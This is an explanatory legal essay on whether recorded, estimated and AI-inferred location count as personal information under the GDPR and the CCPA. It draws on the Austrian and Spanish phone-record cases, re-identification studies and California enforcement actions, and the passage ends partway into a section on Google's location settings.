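# Location as personal information under the GDPR and the CCPA, and whether inferred location counts

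## What location information is, and how the two laws work

The European Union and California both treat a person's location as personal information. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) dates from 2018, and voters amended it heavily in 2020. Both laws developed around positions that phones, networks and apps record. Suppose a woman posts a photo of the view from her balcony, and the site removes the coordinates her phone stored in the file. A stranger gives the photo to a vision-language model (an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text), and the model names her building. Do the two laws treat that answer as they would have treated the coordinates?

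### Recorded, estimated and inferred location

Locations differ in where they come from. A *recorded location* is a position that a device or network has stored as a location record, such as a GPS fix, a phone company's log of cell towers, or the coordinates in the woman's photo file before the site removed them. Such coordinates are metadata, meaning data that accompany a file or message.

An *estimated location* comes from technical data that does not directly record location. The usual example is the IP address, the number a device needs to send and receive anything on the internet. In *Location Data Under Existing Privacy Laws*, a policy brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, Gray and Sanderson (2020) point out that an IP address is often enough to place a user in a city or state.

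An *inferred location* is one that a person or a machine works out from the content of a photo, a video or a piece of writing, without a location record. The balcony photo is one example, and a year of posts that mention a tram terminus, a particular bakery and the noise from a stadium could be another.

Neither law sorts location by source in this way. The source also doesn't determine how precise the location is. An IP address may yield only a city, while a model may use a skyline and a railing to narrow the location to one building. Even a correct location doesn't establish the person's connection to it. Coordinates in a photo file record where the camera was, and a model's answer is a guess at that same spot. Neither shows that the woman lives there, since she may have been a hotel guest.

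### Personal data under the GDPR

Article 4(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if somebody can identify them, directly or indirectly, from details such as their name, location data, an ID number or an online identifier, or from traits that belong to their physical, genetic, economic, cultural or social identity.

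In the definition, location is a clue to who somebody is. If a phone with no name attached spends every night at one house and every weekday in one office, it can probably belong to only one person, so the record of its movements is personal data. Location can also be personal data more directly, as a fact about someone whose name the company already has. Article 4 defines twenty-six terms, but not "location data".

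The definition opens with "any information", which is very broad. According to Utrecht University's *Definition of Personal Data*, guidance for the university's own researchers, the phrase covers opinions as well as facts, and the information need not be true, proven or complete. A pet's name can qualify because it relates to the owner, and posts on a public Instagram page also qualify. The word "identifiable" is the main limit on the definition.

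Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, sets out the test for whether a person is identifiable. The test covers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, including singling them out from a group. It covers means available to other people as well as to the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors, including the cost of identification, the time it would take, the technology available at the time of processing, and technological developments. If nobody could reasonably identify the person from the information, it is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

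Under this test, anonymous information can become personal data when identifying people from it becomes cheaper or faster, even if the information itself hasn't changed.

Two examples from Utrecht University show how the test applies to places. The street address of an office building where many people work is not personal data by itself. It becomes personal data when combined with the fact that Dr. Janssen works there, provided that the building has only one Dr. Janssen. The second example is a dataset of solar panel output that includes each panel's coordinates. The data doesn't appear to be about people, but the coordinates can reveal where a panel's owner lives, so the university advises treating the whole dataset as personal data. Blurring the coordinates enough might take the dataset out of the GDPR's scope, and deleting them probably would.

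How much blurring is enough depends on the surroundings. Gray and Sanderson distinguish the precision of a location (a street corner or a whole city) from its accuracy (whether the device was actually there) and its persistence (one reading, or months of them). All three affect whether a location points to an individual. A fairly vague position in empty countryside may single out one person, while an equally vague one in Times Square would single out nobody. For that reason, Gray and Sanderson think a numerical cut-off, such as a radius in feet, gives companies a clear line but sometimes covers too much and sometimes too little.

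Whether data is personal also depends on who can identify the person. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on this in a case about the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking agency. According to Utrecht University, the judgment means that the same pseudonymised data (data in which codes stand in for names) can be personal for the party that holds the key and anonymous for a recipient with no realistic way to reverse the codes. The European Commission has since proposed rewriting the definition of personal data. For now, whether data is personal has to be assessed separately for each holder.

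### What a controller must do

The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, which covers practically anything one can do with it, including collecting, storing, consulting, combining, sharing and erasing it. A company outside the EU has to comply if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The regulation does not cover purely personal or household activity. It also excludes police investigations, which come under other rules.

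A controller needs a lawful basis before it processes personal data. Article 6 provides six: the person's consent, performance of a contract, compliance with a legal obligation, protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. Consent has to be a clear affirmative act, so silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. Legitimate interests is more flexible. A controller can rely on it without asking anyone, but only if the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh the controller's. Under recital 47, that balance depends in large part on what people could reasonably expect when the controller collected their data. Gray and Sanderson give the example of Wi-Fi analytics, where a company counts phones as they pass its equipment. This processing can rest on legitimate interests if the company strictly limits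 retention and anonymizes the data.

Besides having a lawful basis, the controller must tell people in "clear and plain language" (recital 39) who it is, what it is collecting and why. It must determine its purposes when it collects the data, and any later purpose generally has to be compatible with the original one. It may hold only the data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. It must take every reasonable step to correct or delete inaccurate data. People can ask whether a controller is processing data about them, obtain a copy, and have the data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the controller no longer needs it for its original purpose.

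The GDPR also bans the processing of special category data, which includes data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Location is not on the list, so going by the text of the regulation, a month of someone's movements starts out under the same general rules as most other personal data.

### Personal information under the CCPA

The CCPA was the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in the United States. In November 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which amended the CCPA and did not create a separate statute, according to the California Attorney General's *California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* page. The CPRA's main changes took effect on January 1, 2023. It added a right to correct inaccurate information and a right to limit the use of sensitive information. It also created a regulator, the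 California Privacy Protection Agency, which uses the name CalPrivacy in its *2025 annual report* (2025).

The CCPA binds far fewer organisations than the GDPR does. It covers for-profit businesses that do business in California, that collect consumers' personal information or have others collect it for them, and that decide how and why to process it. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, such a business must also meet at least one of these thresholds:

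- gross annual revenue of $26.625 million or more in the preceding calendar year;
- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more California residents or households;
- earning half or more of its annual revenue from selling or sharing California residents' personal information.

Many guides still give the revenue figure as $25 million, as does the Attorney General's page, which dates from March 2024. Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024), a law firm's note, reports that the figure has since risen in line with the consumer price index. The California Legislature's *Cal. Civ. Code § 1798.199.95* requires CalPrivacy to adjust it on January 1 of every odd-numbered year, so the next adjustment is due in 2027. Government agencies and many nonprofits are "nonbusinesses" under the California Privacy Protection Agency's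 *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations*, in the version in force since the start of 2026, and generally have no duties to consumers under the act. A small company that trades in little data may have none either, even if it can work out where a photograph was taken.

Under the CCPA, a consumer is any California resident, including one who is temporarily out of the state. Personal information is information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that could reasonably be linked with them, directly or indirectly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 435* (2025) contains the full wording. The bill, which stalled in committee in August 2026, would have changed one exception and repeats the other definitions unchanged. Unlike the GDPR, the CCPA includes households in its definition, which suits location data because a home address often points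 to a family before it points to any one member.

A list of examples, lettered A to L, follows the general definition, and location appears in it more than once. Entry A includes postal addresses and IP addresses as identifiers. Entry G is "geolocation data", which the statute does not define. Entry H covers visual and audio information, among other things. Entry K covers inferences drawn from any of the other listed information "to create a profile about a consumer" that reflects things such as the consumer's preferences, characteristics or behavior. The statute defines "infer" broadly, as deriving information, assumptions or conclusions from facts, evidence or another source. The coordinates in a photo file clearly belong under G, but it is much less clear from the list alone where a deduced location belongs.

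Entry L is sensitive personal information, a category that the 2020 measure introduced. It includes *precise* geolocation, which is roughly data from a device that can place someone within 1,850 feet. California therefore treats location more strictly than the GDPR in one respect, because it gives some location data a protected status that the GDPR's list of special categories does not.

California law also provides that personal information can exist in many formats. The statute's examples include printed images, metadata and, since a recent amendment, AI systems "capable of outputting personal information".

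In another respect, the CCPA is much narrower than the GDPR, because its definition of personal information excludes publicly available information. That exception includes information that a business reasonably believes the consumer, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public. The GDPR, as Utrecht University warns its researchers, still applies to personal data that anyone can look up. A photo on a public page may therefore be covered by the GDPR but not by the CCPA.

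### Permission beforehand, or objection afterwards

The largest difference between the two laws is timing. The GDPR forbids processing personal data unless the controller already has a lawful basis. The CCPA mostly lets a business go ahead if it gives notice at or before the point of collection, and then gives consumers rights against it. Consumers can find out what information a business has about them, have it deleted or corrected, and opt out of its sale or of its sharing for advertising that follows them across different companies' sites. They can also limit the use of sensitive information, and a business may not discriminate against anyone for using these rights. The business has 45 days to answer a request to know, delete or correct, extendable to 90, and at most 15 business days to act on an opt-out or a request to limit.

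California law also limits what businesses can do before a consumer objects. Businesses may collect, use and keep personal information only for purposes the consumer would reasonably expect, disclosed purposes compatible with those expectations, or purposes the consumer has agreed to. Even then, what they do must be reasonably necessary and proportionate. A business that knows a child is under 16 needs an opt-in before it sells the child's information. But a business does not have to choose a lawful basis from a list before it begins, and a consumer who never hears about the processing is unlikely to object to it.

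In the EU, the main question is whether location information is personal data. If it is, all the GDPR's duties apply. In California, it also matters whether the information is sensitive, because the right to limit applies only to sensitive personal information. How the business got the information matters too. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency, a common reason for refusing a deletion request is that the business did not collect the information directly from the consumer, though some information from other sources can also be deleted on request. A business can also refuse a correction request if it concludes that the information is more likely than not accurate.

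Only the Attorney General and CalPrivacy can act against most violations, with fines of up to $2,663 for an ordinary one. Consumers can sue only over certain data breaches. The Attorney General's list of stolen information that lets a person sue includes social security numbers, bank details with their passwords, medical information and fingerprints, each together with the person's name, but it does not include location.

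## Phone location records under European law

A mobile network needs a phone's approximate location to deliver calls, so every phone that is on registers with a nearby mast, and the operator's system records the radio cell and the time. In a judgment on such records, Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2023) observed that this happens even when nobody is calling, and that the entries can add up to a profile of someone's movements. Such a log ought to count as personal data if any recorded location does.

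Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a controller holds about them. A man in Austria and a customer in Spain each asked their phone company for their own location records. Both companies refused, and both national regulators sided with the company. The privacy group noyb ("none of your business"), founded by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, backed both customers. In June 2022 The Register covered the two disputes together in *Spain, Austria not convinced location data is personal information*, but the companies had given different reasons for refusing, and only the Austrian one disputed whether the data were personal to the customer.

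### Virgin Telco in Spain

Spain requires mobile operators to record the metadata of calls, text messages and cell-tower logins, despite several rulings of the EU's Court of Justice against this kind of retention. According to noyb's *No right to access your own location data?* (2022), Virgin Telco told a customer that only the authorities could have these records, and only during criminal investigations. The customer complained to the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, in December 2021. The AEPD agreed with the company and added no reasons of its own.

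That argument is incomplete, because a rule about when the police may see someone's data doesn't settle whether that person may see it. Article 23 of the GDPR lets member states restrict the right of access, for instance to protect criminal investigations, but only through legislation, and noyb argued that Spain had no such restriction.

In June 2022 noyb appealed to the Audiencia Nacional, Spain's national court. The AEPD then changed its position and sided with the customer, Virgin Telco did not object, and the court annulled the original decision, as noyb's *Location data is personal data* (2023) reports. The case went back to the AEPD for a new decision. The customer clearly won, but the ruling is a weak precedent because by the end nobody in court was defending the refusal. This account also comes from noyb, which was on the winning side.

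### A1 in Austria, and who was holding the phone

The Austrian customer had a private contract with A1 Telekom Austria. During the pandemic, A1 was using its location data for anonymous movement analyses. noyb's *Cell phone not personal enough for GDPR protection?!* (2023) reports that these analyses led many users to ask what data the company held on them. The customer emailed his request in March 2020. A1 replied with legal explanations of why it did not have to provide a copy, but did not clearly say whether it had stored any location data about him.

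A1's reason was that it knows who signed the contract but not who carries the phone. Parents take out contracts for their children, and employers for their staff. If someone else had the phone, the log would show that person's movements, and A1 would be giving them to the wrong person.

The customer replied with a sworn declaration that he had only ever put the SIM card in one phone, an iPhone 7. He had never lent the phone to anyone, had always kept it close to him, and locked it with his fingerprint and a PIN that only he knew. He had no children, and his partner had her own phone and contract. He also pointed out that A1 let customers give and withdraw privacy consents through an app on the same phone, apparently without concern about who was using it. He added that if A1 had real doubts, it could send a one-time code to the number.

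None of this persuaded the regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde, which had dismissed a similar complaint under the law that preceded the GDPR. In October 2021 it ruled that a declaration could not objectively prove that the complainant had been the phone's user at every moment. In the court case that followed, it added that a phone forgotten in a car keeps producing location data, and that a controller must be almost completely certain whose data it is handing over.

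The regulator also argued that cell records are technical operating data and don't concern the customer at all. In its view, a mast in Klagenfurt registers a phone so that the network can route the next call to it, and the owner's identity is irrelevant. This argument could apply much more widely than the first, since companies create a great many logs for technical reasons. The GDPR's definition of personal data doesn't exempt such logs, and it mentions location data by name.

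The Bundesverwaltungsgericht dismissed the customer's appeal on 3 March 2023 but allowed a further appeal. According to noyb's summary of the ruling, a phone's location is not necessarily its owner's, so the customer had to prove that he alone used the phone, and his declaration wasn't enough. Marco Blocher, a lawyer at noyb, objected that the court demanded proof it also considered practically impossible to provide. noyb also saw a contradiction in treating the records as both too sensitive to release and not personal.

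A1's worry deserves more credit than noyb gives it. The company said that a suspicious employer, a spouse in a custody fight or a stalker might want to see someone else's movements. Such a person would hardly hesitate to sign a false declaration. But A1 could deal with this risk without refusing everyone. The GDPR already requires that a copy not harm the rights of others, and the customer proposed that A1 should need concrete grounds for doubt before refusing, which it did not have in his case.

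The objection is also weaker than it seems, because doubt about whose movements a log shows is no reason to think that it shows nobody's. If his partner had carried his phone for an afternoon, the entries for those hours would relate to her and would still be personal data. Under the Austrian ruling, an operator can hold detailed records of people's movements that no customer can inspect.

In April 2023 the customer's side appealed to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court. The noyb timeline of the case ends with that appeal and lists no ruling.

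### The ePrivacy Directive

A1 also argued in its defence that a more specific EU law, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, displaced the GDPR. The directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. Unlike a regulation, a directive works through national legislation, which in Austria is the Telecommunications Act.

Unlike the GDPR, the directive defines location data. The course notes *Personal Data Protection in the European Union* reproduce Article 2(c), which defines it as data processed in a communications network or by a communications service, "indicating the geographic position of the terminal equipment of a user". Terminal equipment is the user's device, usually a phone. Under Recital 14, the data may include latitude, longitude and altitude, the direction of travel, the level of accuracy, the network cell and the time.

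The directive then divides such data into two kinds. A position that the network needs to carry a message, such as the cell a phone was in when a call arrived, is also *traffic data*, and Article 6 applies. The operator must erase or anonymise it once it is no longer needed for the transmission, with exceptions for billing and, if the customer consents, for marketing and extra services.

Article 9 covers positions more exact than the network needs. An operator may process them only if it has made them anonymous or if the user or subscriber has consented, and only as far and as long as an additional service, such as a local weather alert, requires. Before asking for consent, the operator must explain what type of location data it will process, for what purpose and for how long, and whether a third party will receive it. People who consent can withdraw consent at any time, and they must also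 have a simple, free way to switch the processing off temporarily for each connection or message.

This rule was demanding for its time, but it may rarely have applied since. A1 told the regulator in 2020 that it knew of no service for which anyone asked for this consent, because almost every phone now had a GPS receiver and nobody needed the much rougher position from the network.

The customer argued from Article 9 and its Austrian counterpart that location data are about the phone user. If the law requires the user's consent to process the data, the data must be about that user, since people can consent only to the processing of their own personal data.

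Under Article 95, the GDPR imposes no additional obligations on communications providers where the ePrivacy Directive already sets specific obligations with the same objective. A1 and the regulator concluded that customers were entitled only to an itemised bill. A1 argued that a full copy of the traffic data would reveal the numbers of everyone who had called, including callers who had chosen to hide them. noyb's *Cell phone data not "personal"?* (2021) responds that the directive has no rules on a person's access to their data, so there is nothing for the GDPR to duplicate.

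noyb's reading seems closer to the wording of Article 95. A1's point about callers is a fair one for call lists, but it doesn't carry over to location. An entry that puts a phone near a certain mast at three in the afternoon contains nobody else's number, and where a record does contain one, A1 could black it out. A1 suggested asking the EU's Court of Justice to settle the relationship between the two laws. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht decided the case without doing so.

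### What the narrow definition leaves out

Article 2(c) covers a position only if a network or communications service processes it and it indicates where the user's equipment is. A good deal of location information fails one of these conditions. When a map or dating app reads the phone's GPS receiver, the company behind the app is usually not a communications provider, so Article 9 does not bind it. (A different provision, Article 5(3), generally requires consent before anyone reads information from a device.)

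The contents of messages fall outside the definition too. Austria's act makes this explicit by defining location data and content data separately. If the woman from the previous section sends her balcony photo to a friend, the operator's record of her cell at that moment is location data under the directive. The skyline in the photo is content, even though it may locate her far more precisely than the cell does. The coordinates in the photo file are probably content as well, because the network doesn't need them to deliver the file.

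The GDPR's definition of personal data doesn't mention networks or equipment, and it doesn't make coverage depend on the source of the information. A cell record, a GPS fix and a street that somebody recognises in a picture are all personal data if they relate to an identifiable person. The Court of Justice has addressed how the definition applies to deduced facts in a separate line of rulings.

### Why a phone's movements point to one person

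The EU's data protection authorities had considered the shared-phone problem years before the Austrian case. In May 2011 the Article 29 Working Party, a joint advisory body of national data protection regulators that included Austria's at the time, published *Opinion 13/2011 on Geolocation services on smart mobile devices*. It noted that people keep their phones on them or beside the bed and seldom lend them, and so it treated a smartphone's location as personal data about its owner. The opinion was not binding and interpreted the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the two laws define personal data in much the same way.

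The opinion also placed operators' mast data under the ePrivacy Directive, and apps, phone operating systems and companies that map Wi-Fi routers under general data protection law. Operators and apps would normally need the user's prior, informed consent, but companies that map Wi-Fi routers could rely on their legitimate interests. Location services should be off by default, and users should be able to withdraw consent easily. The regulators were concerned about what a pattern of movements can reveal, such as regular visits to a hospital or a place of worship.

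Removing the customer's name from the log doesn't do much to anonymize it, because the movements themselves are distinctive. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, is the standard evidence. It used fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position by the hour, to the nearest antenna. Four points picked at random from a person's trace, each a place and a time, were enough to distinguish that person from everyone else in the dataset in 95% of cases. Two points were enough in more than half.

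They then made the data coarser by merging neighbouring antennas and lengthening the time windows. The uniqueness of the records fell only slowly, at roughly the one-tenth power of the resolution, so even quite coarse records gave little anonymity.

To identify a person who is unique in a dataset, somebody still has to know four places where the person was, and when. That is often easy, since colleagues know where a person works and friends know where they went on Saturday. A better objection was that 1.5 million people is a small group, and that uniqueness might disappear in records covering a whole country. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye tested this in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021). They estimated that four points would still single out 93% of people among 60 million. The lower bound they could prove mathematically was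 22% with four points and 87% with five.

These results bear on the GDPR's test, which counts singling a person out as a means of identifying them. They also weaken A1's claim that it is totally uncertain who was carrying the phone. A log that places a phone in the cell around the customer's address at night, and in the cell around his office during working days, is decent evidence of who was carrying it, though it wouldn't prove who had it at every hour.

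In Austria, strangers can obtain this kind of information without a court case. Dachwitz reports in *Sicherheitsbehörden lassen sich mit Werbedaten ausspionieren* (netzpolitik.org, 2026) that journalists reconstructed several sensitive movement profiles there, using location data from the online advertising industry that they got through data brokers. Austria's security agencies also use such data.

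## California's definition of precise geolocation

Unlike the EU, California now gives some location data a protected status. The 2018 version of the CCPA listed "geolocation data" as an example of personal information but attached no special rules to it, according to the National Law Review's *Geolocation Takes the Day at Churchill Downs* (2025). In 2020, Proposition 24 created a list of sensitive personal information that included a narrower term, precise geolocation.

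Section 1798.140(w) of the Civil Code defines precise geolocation as "any data that is derived from a device" and that someone uses, or plans to use, to place a consumer within an area no larger than a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet, "except as prescribed by regulations". *Legislative Update and CPPA Positions on Pending Legislation* (Mahoney, 2025), a staff memo to CalPrivacy's board, quotes the definition in full.

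### The circle

A circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres) covers almost exactly one square kilometre. The test compares areas, so the shape doesn't matter. If a company knows only that a man is somewhere in a strip of beach road four kilometres long and 200 metres wide, the area is 0.8 square kilometres and the data are precise enough. San Francisco covers about 120 square kilometres, so knowing only that someone is in the city isn't nearly precise enough.

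Most other states with similar privacy laws chose a radius of 1,750 feet (533 metres), as Virginia did in its Consumer Data Protection Act of 2021. A circle of that radius covers about a tenth less area than California's. The difference will rarely decide a case, because a phone's GPS receiver is usually accurate to within metres and an IP address usually gives only a town.

California's and Virginia's definitions differ more in their other wording than in the radius. Virginia covers information "derived from technology" that identifies a person's specific location "with precision and accuracy" within the radius, and it excludes the content of communications, which probably covers a photo sent in a private message. California's definition has neither an accuracy requirement nor an exclusion for content. If a company tries to place people in particular buildings but often picks the wrong one,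 its data can still qualify in California because the company intends to locate them within the radius.

Section 1798.185 of the CCPA authorizes regulations that further define precise geolocation, including for sparsely populated areas, where a 1,850-foot radius may be too small to protect privacy. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations in force since the start of 2026 list precise geolocation as sensitive personal information but don't define it further. The same radius therefore applies to a rancher whose nearest neighbour lives three kilometres away and to someone in downtown Los Angeles.

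### The purpose of locating someone

Because the definition depends on use, the same data can count as precise geolocation at one time and not at another. If a photo-printing shop receives files with coordinates stored in them and its software doesn't use them, the coordinates aren't precise geolocation, because nobody is using them to locate anyone. They become precise geolocation if the marketing team later extracts them to map where customers spend their weekends.

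The definition doesn't specify whose use of the data counts. A data broker that sells raw GPS trails might argue that it never locates anyone itself, but it would have trouble denying that it intends its buyers to do so.

A weather app that reads a position accurate to a few metres but uses only the name of the town is a harder case. Read literally, the definition excludes this position data, because the app uses it only to locate the user within a town. The argument for exclusion would be weaker if the app kept the exact position, because its operator would have to explain why.

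California's wording also avoids much of the Austrian dispute over who was holding the phone. The condition depends on the business's purpose, so a company that uses a phone's position to find the owner meets it even if the owner left the phone in the car.

### Derived from a device

The CCPA defines a device as any physical object that can connect to the internet, directly or indirectly, or to another device. Phones, cars, video doorbells and most digital cameras qualify, and the device doesn't have to belong to the person it locates. The act doesn't define "derived".

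A GPS fix easily meets the definition because the phone computes the position itself. The coordinates in a photo file are also clearly derived from a device, since the phone wrote them there, so their status depends only on whether somebody uses them, or intends to use them, to locate a consumer. A city-level IP lookup doesn't qualify because the area is too large, whether or not the data counts as derived from a device. If a company combined the IP address with other records and narrowed the result to a street, the area would no longer be too large.

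The remaining case is the street address that a vision-language model infers from the pixels of the balcony photo. The address meets the area requirement because a building is much smaller than the circle, and it meets the purpose requirement when someone gives the model the photo to find the woman. Whether it is precise geolocation therefore depends on how one reads "derived from a device".

On the broad reading, an address inferred from a photo qualifies as precise geolocation if the photo came from a phone. The definition covers "any data", and the act elsewhere defines "infer" as deriving information from facts or another source, so an inferred fact is a derived one under the act. Section 1798.194 also requires courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes. Even if the address didn't qualify, the photo would on this reading, because it is data from a device and whoever runs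 it through the model is using it to locate a consumer.

On the narrow reading, only the device's own position data count, such as satellite fixes, cell records and Wi-Fi positions. The best argument for this reading is that nearly all the digital data a business holds reached it through some device. If that were enough, a customer who types a delivery address into a laptop would be supplying precise geolocation, and every online shop would hold sensitive information about everyone it delivers to. Yet the act lists postal addresses among its ordinary identifiers. If the words about the device exclude anything, they must require more than that the data passed through a device.

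The broad reading can avoid this objection if it is limited to what a device has sensed. The photo would still count because a camera senses the skyline, but the delivery address would not, because a keyboard only passes on what somebody typed. Oddly, the woman's photo would then qualify while a year of her written posts would not, even if a model worked out the same building from both.

### What the history and the guidance favour

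The limited drafting history tends to support the narrow reading. The National Law Review article says that laws typically define precise geolocation as latitude and longitude coordinates that come from a device such as a cellphone and show where the device is. Practitioners use the term this way, but their usage is not authority for what voters enacted.

A 2022 bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB2488*, would have required public agencies to get either a subpoena or warrant for the "particular device from which precise geolocation data is derived" or the consent of whoever possessed it. That device is evidently the one being tracked. But the bill concerned public agencies and, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2488* (2022), died in committee, so a court would give it little weight. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that a broader 2025 proposal would have named images from licence plate readers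 and facial recognition. Its sponsors may have thought the existing definition didn't clearly cover such images.

When the Legislature added neural data to the sensitive list in 2024, however, it excluded anything "inferred from nonneural information". The definition of precise geolocation contains no such exclusion, which suggests that it can cover inferred location. The argument would be stronger if the same people had written both provisions at the same time, but voters adopted the geolocation definition four years before legislators wrote the neural data exclusion.

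CalPrivacy's regulations don't address the question, but their examples of precise geolocation all involve an app reading a phone's position. The apps are a directions app, a game that doesn't need the player's location, and a dating service, and none of the examples involves a picture. Mahoney's memo comes nearest to official support for a wider view, since it describes location data as collected by cameras and automated licence plate readers as well as phones. However, Mahoney was recommending a bill, not interpreting the act, and wrote "location data" where the statute has "precise geolocation". The memo's footnote for the definition cites the entry for ordinary geolocation data.

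The narrow reading seems more likely to win because it gives effect to the words about the device and fits the examples. But a court that took the liberal-construction rule seriously could adopt the version limited to sensing without straining the text. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the point.

### The right to limit

Under section 1798.121, a consumer can tell a business to stop using or disclosing sensitive information beyond what an average consumer would expect for the goods or services requested. The directions app can still use its customer's position after such a request, but the game cannot. Businesses can also use or disclose the information for some other purposes, such as investigating security breaches and fraud or giving police a customer's location in a suspected kidnapping.

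A business can't require an account or a verified identity before it acts on the request. It must pass the request on to its service providers and to any third party that received the data after the consumer made the request but before the business complied. It must then wait twelve months before asking the consumer to change their mind.

California's limits on the use of precise geolocation apply only after the consumer requests them. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Precise Geolocation Recent Trends and Enforcement* notes that California, unlike Virginia, does not require opt-in consent for precise geolocation.

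What the right adds to the opt-out from sale and sharing is control over a company that keeps the data and studies it in-house.

The right to limit the use of sensitive information has a large exception for information that a business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". CalPrivacy's example is a website that lets people search for articles about health conditions, which can use what they type to find the articles as long as it draws no conclusions about them. A navigation company could probably rely on the exception if it used its customers' trips to correct its road maps, but it could not if it used them to guess which drivers attend a mosque.

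This exception creates another problem for the balcony photo, because even if the woman persuaded a court that her address was derived from a device, the company could reply that finding out where someone lives isn't inferring a characteristic. CalPrivacy's definition of profiling includes predicting a person's location or movements, which suggests that location can be a fact about the person like any other. But that definition was written for other rules, and whether a location is a "characteristic" under section 1798.121 remains unsettled. If the company then estimated her income from the neighbourhood, the exception would no longer help it.

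The label also triggers a risk assessment. Before a business starts processing sensitive information, it must weigh the privacy risks against the benefits in writing. For processing that was already under way, it has until the end of 2027. A business must also do an assessment, whether or not the label applies, when it uses automated processing to infer things such as someone's health or interests from their presence in a "sensitive location". These locations include hospitals, food pantries, union offices and places of worship. The regulations don't restrict how the business learned that the person was there, so a presence worked out from a photograph could count.

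### Location outside the label

Geolocation data that is not precise is still personal information, so the CCPA still applies to a business that decides its data are not precise geolocation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *Precise geolocation information* (2025), confirms this. CalChamber's *AB 322 (Ward) Precise Geolocation Information* (2025), a business coalition's letter opposing the bill, relied on this two-level structure.

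So a city-level position still has all the general protections. One of them limits uses that consumers wouldn't expect. CalPrivacy's example is a flashlight app that collects "geolocation information", and it doesn't specify how precise that information is. An address that a model infers may also fall under the CCPA's separate rules on inferences.

The main risk for a business is ending its analysis once it decides that a location doesn't meet the definition in section 1798.140(w). The consumer loses only the right to limit what the company does with the location internally. She keeps her other rights, provided that the information isn't publicly available.

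### The 2025 sweep

On 10 March 2025 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the location data industry. His office sent letters to advertising networks, data brokers and mobile app providers, telling each company that it might be violating the CCPA and asking for information about its practices. According to Bloomberg Government's *California AG Conducts Inquiry Into Location Data Industry* (2025), the app providers share location data with the brokers and advertisers. The National Law Review reports that the investigation focuses on how companies carry out requests to stop selling data and to limit the use of sensitive data. HSF Kramer adds that the announcement included a reminder to app makers to provide a link or setting for opting out.

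No public penalty is known to have come from this sweep. The California Attorney General's *Privacy & Identity Theft* page links the settlements with Sling TV and Sephora to other sweeps and lists none from this one. Some recipients may have changed their practices after getting a letter, without any public record of it.

### General Motors and later cases

California's largest case over recorded location followed a review of connected cars that CalPrivacy started in 2023 and a 2024 New York Times report that carmakers were sharing driving data with insurers. On 8 May 2026 the Attorney General and four district attorneys announced a settlement with General Motors in the case (California Attorney General, *Consumers Must Be in the Driver's Seat*, 2026).

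The complaint alleged that from 2020 to 2024 GM sold the names, contact details, geolocation data and driving behaviour of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis. GM had collected the data through OnStar, its service for directions and emergency help. The brokers wanted to build a driver rating to sell to car insurers. GM's privacy policy stated that it did not sell driving or location data.

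GM agreed to pay $12.75 million, the largest CCPA penalty up to then, subject to court approval. It also has to stop selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, delete most of the driving data it still holds within 180 days unless customers expressly consent to GM keeping it, and ask the two brokers to delete theirs. GM reportedly earned about $20 million from the sales nationwide. The sales didn't raise Californian drivers' premiums, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates.

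Hunton's *California AG Announces Record $12.75M Settlement with GM*, a law firm's note, describes the data as including precise geolocation, while the Attorney General's account of the complaint refers only to "geolocation data". The case didn't depend on this difference, because the duties GM had breached apply to all personal information. GM had failed to give notice, had used the data for a purpose customers wouldn't expect, and had kept it long after OnStar needed it. The state could therefore bring its biggest location case without proving that any of the data was sensitive.

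Later cases have involved companies that handle location data, but location was not the deciding issue. In October 2026 Lyft settled for $1.8 million because its app had no way to opt out of the sale of personal information, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). The 2025 announcement had warned app makers about this failing, so the settlement may be connected to the sweep, but the summary of the settlement mentions neither the sweep nor location. CalPrivacy's list of enforcement actions (2026) includes a $375,703 fine for Ford, which had made opting out needlessly difficult.

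On 13 August 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) announced a $52,400 fine against Cybba, a Boston data broker that sells geolocation data for targeted advertising. The fine was for failing to register with the state as a data broker on time, not for selling the data. The same day, AB 322, which would have banned businesses from selling precise geolocation, stalled in committee.

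## How Google estimated location from IP addresses and searches

General Motors sold location data that its cars had recorded. Google's location cases are less clear-cut, because Google also estimated where people were from their IP addresses, nearby Wi-Fi routers and what they typed into its products. It kept doing this after people turned off the setting that seemed to control all of it.

### Two settings

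Since about 2009, Google accounts have had a setting called Location History, which is off unless the user turns it on. When it is on, Google uses the phone's sensors to locate it indoors and outdoors, and builds a chronological map of everywhere the user has been.

A second setting, Web & App Activity, is on by default and saves what people do in Google's products, along with their location. If somebody asked Google Assistant who wrote a certain book, Google would store when and where they asked.

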